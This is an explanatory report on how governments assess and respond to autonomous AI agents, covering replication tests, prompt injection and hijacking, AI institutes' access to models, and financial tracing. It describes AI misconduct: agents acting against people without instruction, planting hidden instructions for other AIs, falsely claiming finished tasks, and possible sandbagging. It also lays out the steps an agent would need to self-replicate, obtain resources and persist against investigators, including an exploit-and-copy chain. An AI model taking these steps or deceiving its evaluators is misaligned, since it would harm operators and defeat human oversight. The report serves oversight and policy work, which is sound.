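# How governments assess and respond to autonomous AI: expert teams, financial intelligence and incident response

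## What AI autonomy risk is and which public bodies deal with it

Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI agent causes harm by acting over many steps without effective human direction. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or making payments, in pursuit of a goal. Businesses and governments use agents for work such as programming, customer service and research, largely because agents need little supervision. This also creates the risk, because an agent working unattended can do damage for hours before anyone checks on it.

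The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents under test at the institute acted against real people and organisations without being told to. The institute (AISI) is a UK government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Governments now have to judge whether a given model could plan over long periods, copy itself and pay for its own operation. They also have to know what they could do about an agent that is already breaking the limits set by its operator, the person or organisation running it.

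### How an agent works through a long task

Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself, such a model can explain how to move a website to a new server but cannot move it. Developers therefore surround the model with software, called scaffolding, that passes its output to other programs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists the usual parts of an agent: the model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning workflow.

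Suppose an operator asks an agent to move that website. The software sends the model the goal and a list of tools. The model writes a short plan and a first command, perhaps to list the files on the old server. The software runs the command and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before writing the next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit on time or cost. If a command fails, the error message also goes into the record, and the model usually tries something else. None of these steps requires a person. An operator can make the software wait for approval before certain actions, such as payments, but can just as easily switch that requirement off, so an agent's autonomy depends partly on its settings.

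A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. Errors accumulate over such a task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, would finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9 per cent per step, it would finish about 90 per cent of the time. Small gains in reliability therefore make much longer tasks feasible. An agent that repairs its own errors will do better than these figures suggest.

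Memory is also a problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and the record of a long task outgrows that limit. The software can save notes or start sub-agents, each of which does part of the task with a fresh record. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used sub-agents in some of their experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, where one agent broke into a computer and another copied the model onto it. Anyone investigating such a run has to piece together what happened from several records.

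The scaffolding also complicates testing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in late 2024 the best scaffolding raised average success on a set of software problems by almost 40 per cent over the best models with minimal scaffolding. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do. A low score can result from a weak model or weak elicitation, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

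### What an agent would need to run outside anyone's control

An ordinary agent stops when its operator closes the program or the model's developer cuts off access. To keep running anyway, it would probably have to self-replicate, which means setting up working copies of itself on other computers. Official texts also call this self-proliferation or autonomous replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a strict standard, requiring the agent to create a complete, functional replica without human supervision, including the model's weights, the application code and the environment in which they run. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

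The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for this ability, breaks it into four parts:

- **Obtaining money or computing power.** Renting a server takes an account, a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as almost the same thing as the ability to acquire resources, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services.
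- **Obtaining its own weights.** Developers of closed models keep the file on guarded servers, and an agent that uses such a model normally has no access to it.
- **Starting copies on other machines.** The agent has to move a very large file to a computer with suitable processors, install the software that runs it and check that the copy responds.
- **Keeping the copies running.** Bills fall due, owners of hacked machines repair them, and investigators look for the copies. An agent would have to retain access through all of this or replace what it lost.

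AISI derived the list by adapting fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from a failure to the conditions it requires. If all four abilities are necessary, a model that lacks one of them probably cannot replicate, however good it is at the rest. Passing a separate test of each ability is weaker evidence that a model can replicate, because it might still fail to carry them out in sequence, undetected, on real networks.

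Even the reassuring inference depends on which route the evaluators had in mind. The second step is almost trivial for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. An agent can also break into a computer instead of paying for one, as the agents that Air and colleagues tested did on machines the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable. Or it might leave the weights where they are and run many copies of its scaffolding through a paid account with the developer, though the developer could then shut them all off. So an identity check that defeats every current model would block only some ways of getting resources.

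*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It names three conditions for this: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term more loosely, for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. This looser definition is more useful for planners because it includes events that responders may still be able to end. Autonomy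 risk covers both definitions, along with much smaller incidents, such as an agent that empties a company's account without ever copying itself.

### Misuse, hijacking and uninstructed action

When an agent does harm, the right response depends on where the instruction came from.

In misuse, a person directs the agent to do the harm. For example, somebody might release an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer and uses a model to work out how to break into each one. Misuse is close to ordinary crime, and the response is similar to a criminal investigation, which involves identifying the person, securing the evidence and closing the accounts.

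In a hijacking, an outsider takes over someone else's agent. A common technique is prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. It can work because a model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly hard to defend against because the text comes from outside the operator's control. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to a firm's finances and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments under the agent's identity, leaving logs that look legitimate. The operator is a victim in such a case, and responders need to shut the attacker out, revoke the agent's credentials and warn others who use the same tool.

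Uninstructed action occurs when an agent exceeds its task without being told to by its operator or an attacker. For example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. There may be no offender to arrest or intruder to shut out. The operator has to stop the agent and any similar ones, preserve the records and find the cause before restarting. The developer also needs to be told, because the same model is probably in use elsewhere. A significant action of this kind is a control incident. US agencies have used the term "SI control incident" since October 2026. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection.

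Other classifications are possible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering one set of guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The second set would cover both misuse and actions nobody instructed. A NIST presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), sorts incidents by the part AI plays, for instance as the target of an attack or as a deceiver working for the attacker. A security team deciding what to protect may well prefer that approach. Sorting incidents by the source of the instruction seems more useful to a government deciding whether there is anyone to pursue and, if so, whom.

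Events will not always fit one category. One of the agents in the AISI incident tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up, so an uninstructed action could have started a hijacking. The three cases can also look identical from outside, because a bank sees only a payment and a network owner sees only an intrusion. Telling them apart requires the record of what the agent read and what its operator told it, which the operator or developer usually holds.

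### Which public bodies gather the evidence

AI testing institutes examine models directly, often before release. AISI runs agents on long tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking skill, to learn what a model can do under known conditions. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then CAISI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI in official communications, and the center's present name matches that order. A US document about "SI" may therefore concern ordinary AI systems.

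Cybersecurity agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, collect reports of intrusions and the technical traces they leave. They are well placed to notice an AI agent that breaks into computers, but not one that pays to rent them.

Financial intelligence units (FIUs), such as FinCEN in the US and AUSTRAC in Australia, are the national agencies that receive and analyse reports of suspicious transactions. They may see an AI agent's transactions without detecting the agent itself.

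Law enforcement agencies can compel a bank, cloud company or unwilling operator to hand over records, usually with a court's approval, and can seize equipment. These powers generally depend on a suspected crime, which can be hard to establish when an AI agent acted without instructions and no person intended the harm.

Emergency planners write plans for large disruptions and test them in exercises. Their work produces evidence about the government itself, such as who has the authority to order a shutdown and how long it takes to reach them.

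### How a payment passes through the financial rules

The financial terms come largely from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its standards require banks and other regulated firms to carry out customer due diligence, which includes establishing who the customer is, a step often called KYC ("know your customer"). A firm that suspects funds are linked to crime must send a suspicious transaction report to the financial intelligence unit (FIU). The same duties apply to virtual asset service providers (VASPs), businesses such as cryptocurrency exchanges that exchange, transfer or hold digital assets for customers.

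In a hypothetical case, an agent sells software for 5,000 dollars and uses the proceeds to rent servers. The buyer has an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, which checked the buyer's passport when the account was opened. The buyer purchases a stablecoin there, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and sends it to an account at a second exchange that somebody opened for the agent using their own identity documents. Both exchanges are virtual asset service providers (VASPs), so the Travel Rule applies, which requires information on the sender and recipient to accompany transfers between regulated firms. The second exchange therefore has the names of both the buyer and the person who opened the agent's account.

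Minutes later the coins move to an unhosted wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet controlled directly by whoever has its secret key, without a regulated firm in between. Here the agent has the key, and it pays a server company that accepts stablecoins. Staff at the second exchange notice that the account forwards everything it receives, a familiar sign of laundering, and send a suspicious transaction report. An analyst at the FIU can see the two names, the amount, the time and the wallet's address, and can often follow later payments from that address on the currency's public ledger. If the police get involved, they may ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the coins, which some issuers can do.

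It may be impossible to tell from this trail that software gave the payment orders. The person who opened the second account might be a criminal using an agent, or an honest trader whose agent has been hijacked or has exceeded its task. Proof of automation would not be suspicious in itself either. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly available finance-related connectors, which link AI systems to outside tools, and found that a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions as well as read data.

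A laboratory test, by contrast, can establish that a model is able to open a wallet and rent a server, but not whether any agent is doing so today. This report therefore considers what a government can learn from each of several sources (staffing records, tests, incident reports, economic trials, financial reports, network records and exercises) about what an agent could do, what one has done, and whether anyone could stop it.

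## How expert teams in government are staffed, funded and given access to models

To judge what an AI agent could do, a government needs specialists and a model for them to test. It can hire the specialists, but the models belong to a few companies, most of them American. In both the UK and the US, those companies choose whether to provide access to them.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, when he was prime minister. Companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", he told the New York Times in an article that also ran in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud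 and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department at the time. Kyle also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, and closer work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

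Those examples are all things that people might do with AI, but autonomy stayed on the institute's list of subjects. In *AI Security Institute*, a ministerial answer to the House of Lords, Lloyd of Effra (2025) named risks from autonomous systems alongside cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse. The published staff total does not show how many people work on each.

The size of the institute's staff is a little uncertain. DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total, from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, so one of the two figures is probably imprecise.

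The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million. Mint's *AI oversight* reports £240 million awarded in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, so the £360 million presumably includes earlier grants. The annual budget works out at about £660,000 for each of the 100 technical staff, far more than a civil service salary, so most of the money probably goes on computing power, research grants and other staff. Computing power is particularly important for work on autonomy, which involves running agents through long tasks repeatedly.

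Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute pays less than the private sector but has still brought top technical people into government. The institute tells applicants that its structure lets it operate like a startup, and that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads one of its red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses), went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Part of the appeal may be that staff can attack the models of several competing companies, which they couldn't do at any one company. Recruiting from these companies brings in people who know how the models work, but it also means that some evaluators are judging former, and perhaps future, employers.

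In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. Within it the institute belongs to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The move brought AISI, which tests AI, closer to the prime minister and put it in the same office as the AI Taskforce, which runs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI across the public sector.

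Some peers worried about the disruption, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported. Lionel Tarassenko said in the debate that a reorganisation of this kind takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, pointed out that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would now attend Cabinet.

AISI's advice can reach the prime minister directly. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She reports directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and divides her week between Downing Street and the institute. The institute's two directors signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell,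 2026), dated 29 November 2026, and Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. At the same hearing Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

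Ministers can hear from AISI within a day, but the MPs who are supposed to check on them have had to wait longer. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complains that the institute took almost two months to answer a request to meet and then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### The US center and its changing mission

CAISSI has changed its name twice, and its purpose has changed too. As the US AI Safety Institute, it signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the center the main government contact for industry on testing, joint research and best practice in commercial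 AI.

New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements allow the center to evaluate models before and after release, and to do some of the work in classified settings. One of their stated purposes is to help the government understand international competition in AI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

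The center also writes standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) describes a programme that includes research on securing and identifying agents, which might eventually help investigators establish whose agent did something. The programme also aims for wide adoption of agents and US dominance in the technology. AISI has no such commercial remit, although neighbouring teams in the Cabinet Office do.

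The New York Times and Mint both put the center's budget at about $10 million a year. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. The gap in capacity is probably smaller, because evaluators from other parts of the US government can join the center's tests. They also give it regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists that the center convenes. Their own agencies presumably pay their salaries, so the center's budget and headcount would not include them.

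In June 2026 a US executive order added a voluntary federal framework for government access to models before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI (the Royal United Services Institute), explains that the order provides for developers to give the government a preview of "covered models" before any other trusted partner sees them. The threshold for a covered model is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the government previewed every model that met it.

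Developers have good reason to cooperate with a voluntary preview, because the same government can put pressure on them in other ways. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In August a group of senators asked the administration what process and standards it used when it limited access to models. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (US Senate, 2026) called for a public and technically grounded framework, and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days.

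### The EU AI Office and other institutes

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal power that AISI lacks. Under Article 92 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, and the Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

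The office may use Article 92 to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the developer's documents do not settle the matter, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The article does not set up a routine test before release. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little experience by which to judge it. ITPro's *Reports*, written that month, noted that parts of the Act requiring developers to test their models had just come into effect.

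Other countries have mostly followed the British pattern. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and the New York Times also lists China, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia. Several of these organisations use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, as do evaluators in the US. Sharing a tool makes their results easier to compare, but it also means that a flaw in the software could affect all of their judgements.

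### How an assessment runs, and who can refuse

AISI assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and much of the timetable is public. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive it.

This kind of assessment begins when a developer tells the institute that a model is coming. DSIT reported that AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers, so they do not have to negotiate from scratch each time. But the agreements depend on goodwill, and AISI cannot stop a developer from declining, offering a less capable version or sending the model late.

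The developer then decides what to send. A released product usually refuses dangerous requests, so testing it alone might measure the refusals and miss what the model can do. NIST says that developers frequently give its evaluators models with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, configurations that it had not made public, and internal security information. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the researchers also had early safeguards to attack and data from the classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs.

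Evaluators assessing autonomy would also want records of a model's reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. These records can help show whether an agent knowingly broke a limit or misunderstood it. NIST's announcement of the May agreements does not mention them.

Testing comes next, and how long it takes depends on what the team is testing for. Davies's team attacks a chatbot's safeguards with a program that sends thousands of automated prompts, and needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. Autonomy takes longer to test because an agent may need many hours to complete a single long task, and testers need repeated attempts to find out how much it can do. If a developer allows only a few days for testing, the quality of the autonomy results is likely to drop first.

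The institute reports its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and then reports back. Anthropic changed its defences in this way after the earlier tests, according to eWeek. Later tests can find the same faults, but the main practical benefit of testing before release is that the developer can try to fix them before people are using the model.

Ministers and security agencies also receive advice, and the public sometimes gets a version of the results. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Testing may have begun well before the announcement, so the gap shows only how quickly AISI published.

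In the UK, the developer decides whether to release a model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that UK regulators have no power to test an AI system before release or to block the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. If AISI concluded that a model could copy itself and pay its own running costs, it could tell the developer, warn the prime minister and publish the evidence, but the developer could still lawfully release the model.

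### Why totals reveal little about judgement

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI both publish totals, but AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations. A single model may go through several evaluations, so 40 evaluations could cover fewer than 30 models. The British figure is also hard to track over time. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer from October 2025, gave it as over 30 models, and DSIT's report the following July still gave it as "more than 30".

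A coverage rate would be more useful than either total, but calculating it requires knowing which models AISI did not see. When an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models it is testing. There may be good commercial reasons for this, but it means Parliament cannot tell whether a company refused access or AISI decided not to test its model.

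Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful responses. About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, though that rate depends on which attacks the testers chose and how often they repeated them. The results are good evidence that safeguards fail, but they have little bearing on whether the institute would recognise a model that could run a long operation unaided, where one missed ability might matter more than thousands of successful prompts.

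According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained that the UK and US institutes use different tests. Some critics conclude that such tests cannot establish whether a model is safe. An evaluator might reasonably reply that this goes too far, because two teams using different methods may catch different faults. But when the teams disagree, a minister has no obvious way to decide which is right.

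To assess the evaluators' judgement, an auditor would need to compare what they predicted before a release with what the model later did. The auditor would especially want to see cases in which evaluators did not find an ability that somebody else later brought out. Even well-funded and talented teams need this check. AISI was already the best-funded institute of its kind when the July 2026 incident occurred in its own tests.

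### The US request to withhold models from Britain

The weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can withhold a model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic gave no public explanation at first.

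A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim if a model can find unrepaired security flaws, but Britain, a US ally, had to wait to examine a model that some US organisations were already using.

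The British government responded publicly that AISI still had plenty of access. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported the Cabinet Office's statement that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, similarly told a parliamentary committee in writing that the institute could test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

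This is a fair argument about capability, since leading companies often reach similar levels within months of each other. It is much weaker for actions that agents take without instruction, because whether an agent respects its limits depends partly on how its developer trained it. Good behaviour by an OpenAI agent is therefore poor evidence that an Anthropic agent will behave well.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would again see leading models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the first news of the reversal. For Anthropic's models, the interruption had begun by 1 September, so it lasted about six weeks.

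Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### The argument over compulsory access

Two parliamentary committees want the law changed. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator able to enforce it. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of a statutory power to access models and the lack of any power to stop unsafe development.

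That committee wants a regulator separate from AISI that could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. This separation may make developers more willing to show AISI's engineers an unfinished model, because the engineers could not fine them for what they find, although developers would surely realise that the findings could reach the regulator.

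Ministers have resisted giving AISI statutory powers, but less firmly over time. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get such powers, Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. By August 2026, Narayan was telling Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing if it seemed likely to help, though he did not want to obsess over the mechanism. He also described Britain's early access to models as "really, really unique", shared only with the US.

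Supporters of the voluntary system think this access comes from trust. In a June 2026 exchange that appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government told the House of Lords that AISI gets models early because developers respect it. Anthropic's earlier cooperation gives this view some support, since it included unfinished safeguards and internal security information. It is hard to write a law that would obtain such things from an unwilling company without long arguments over what it covered. But a legal minimum need not stop a company from offering more.

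An institute that depends on companies' goodwill might also be tempted to go easy on them. AISI's public record shows little sign of this, since The Next Web calls it one of the most direct critics of how frontier agents behave.

This debate often confuses access to a model with the power to stop its release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Commons exchange from May 2026 in which Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, and the minister replied that some of the images were already illegal. Dodds was describing a failure that followed testing, so access alone would not have prevented it. Prevention would also have required a test for that particular harm and someone with the authority to act on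 the results.

In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Later answers have differed mainly over what that purpose should be. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, judge that the institute has been highly effective but can no longer count on privileged access to models. They want it to do more work that depends less on early access, such as helping to set requirements for private testing firms and researching ways to identify and trace agents. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. The select committee, reporting a day later, was content with the institute as a source of evidence but thought a regulator was also needed. At the end of the month, Burnham gave the institute a larger role abroad, offering its expertise to other countries and saying that it would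 publish details of proposed international standards.

A British statute probably would not have solved the problem of September. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations, so a law that made testing a condition of sale in the UK would not have applied to it. A broader law would have left Anthropic with a British demand that conflicted with an American request, and the company's offices, computers and most powerful regulator are in the US. Compulsory access would be more useful in the ordinary case, when a developer wants British customers but would prefer not to wait for a test. The EU will probably provide the first good evidence on this. If the AI Office starts using Article 92, it should be possible to compare what a developer hands over under threat of a fine with what AISI has been getting by asking.

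## Tests of self-replication and of obtaining resources

Evaluators with access to a model can test whether it could copy itself and pay for the copies. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, the first detailed government test of self-replication. It tests the four abilities in AISI's breakdown of replication separately, without requiring an agent to use them all in sequence.

### What RepliBench tests

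The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, although the AI Security Institute's announcement also gives the number of tasks as 65. Some versions of a task are harder than others. In one family, for example, the agent must copy a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength. The testers ran the agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

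| Domain | Example of a task | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud-computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks | Good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; complete failure at the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy weights to another server despite security measures | Trouble with the more realistic defences |
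| Replicating onto computers | Set up a working copy that can then set up another | Weak |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Weak, especially at building lasting deployments from scratch |

AISI mentions seven models in its announcement and charts the results of the five strongest. The best one, which Air and colleagues identify as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 for the hardest versions of the tasks.

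For the identity check, an agent had to produce a photograph of a fabricated identity card and a matching selfie, good enough to fool a simple KYC system. Many models wrote code to draw a card out of basic shapes, while others used an image generator or combined the two methods. None of them passed, and AISI concluded that models would struggle to get into the ordinary financial system without human help. But better image generators came out soon after the tests, and AISI expected scores on this check to improve substantially, so the failure should not be treated as a current result.

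Some scores may also have been low because the models were unwilling to do the tasks. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue once they noticed that their environment was simulated. An agent whose operator had trained it to ignore ethical concerns might have scored higher.

### Two calculations for reading the scores

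RepliBench uses pass@10 scores, which give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model can therefore score above 50 per cent on a task that it fails more than nine times in ten. For example, if a model has a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt, its chance of failing all ten is 0.93 to the power of 10, or about 48 per cent, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 52 per cent.

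Pass@10 is a reasonable measure of danger, because an agent with plenty of time could keep trying, but it is a poor measure of reliability. AISI wrote that the latest models could "reliably succeed" at many of the subtasks. That may be true, but a pass@10 score just over 50 per cent does not establish it. Failed attempts are also riskier in the real world than in a sandbox. A bank that has rejected one forged passport may check the next one more carefully, and a failed break-in can alert the owner of the network.

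The other difficulty is combining the scores for separate steps. If replication takes five independent steps and an agent succeeds at each 80 per cent of the time, it will complete all five only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 5).

The five steps may well not be independent. A model that is good at setting up one server is probably good at setting up another, and a run that starts on a badly defended network is likely to stay easy. If the same 80 per cent of runs succeeded at every step, the overall success rate would be 80 per cent. But an early step can also make a later one more likely to fail. The agent might break in by a method that sets off an alarm, or fill so much of its working record with the break-in that it loses track of the copying. If each step failed in a different fifth of the runs, no run would succeed. Separate tests of the five steps therefore show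 only that the overall rate is somewhere between 0 and 80 per cent.

Testing the whole sequence avoids this problem. Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, did so in experiments in May 2026. Their agents had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to obtain login details, take control of the server, copy a model's weights onto it, start the model and get a reply from it. Of 47 runs in which the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B did not refuse the task, 45 found the application, 34 got the login details and 30 took full control. Only 15 then started the sub-agent meant to do the copying, the sharpest drop in the sequence, and 9 (19 per cent) ended with a working copy. At every other step, at least three quarters of the runs that reached it succeeded.

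### Results since RepliBench

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench families. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent on them, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the pass@10 scores from April, because they are success rates and cover only part of the benchmark. General autonomy had also risen. By mid-2025, models succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, up from under 5 per cent in late 2023.

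The models were still best at simplified versions of obtaining computing power and money, and still struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found no model reasoning openly about it. In a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and behaved differently. AISI accepts that its monitors could miss sandbagging that a model did not write down.

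Models have since become much better at the later steps. Air and colleagues gave the same task to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The oldest, Opus 4 from May 2025, took full control of the target server in every run but rarely got further, and it produced a working copy in 6 per cent of the runs it did not refuse. Opus 4.5 did so in 16 per cent and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent. The last figure represents 29 of only 36 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent, but the rise is far too large to be chance.

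The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's and showed only that they could copy a different model. The percentages also leave out refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33 per cent of the runs it accepted, but it refused more than half of all runs, and if refusals count as failures the rate is 15 per cent. The lower figure may better indicate what an outsider could get the product to do. Refusals matter less for an open-weight model, because its users can train it not to refuse.

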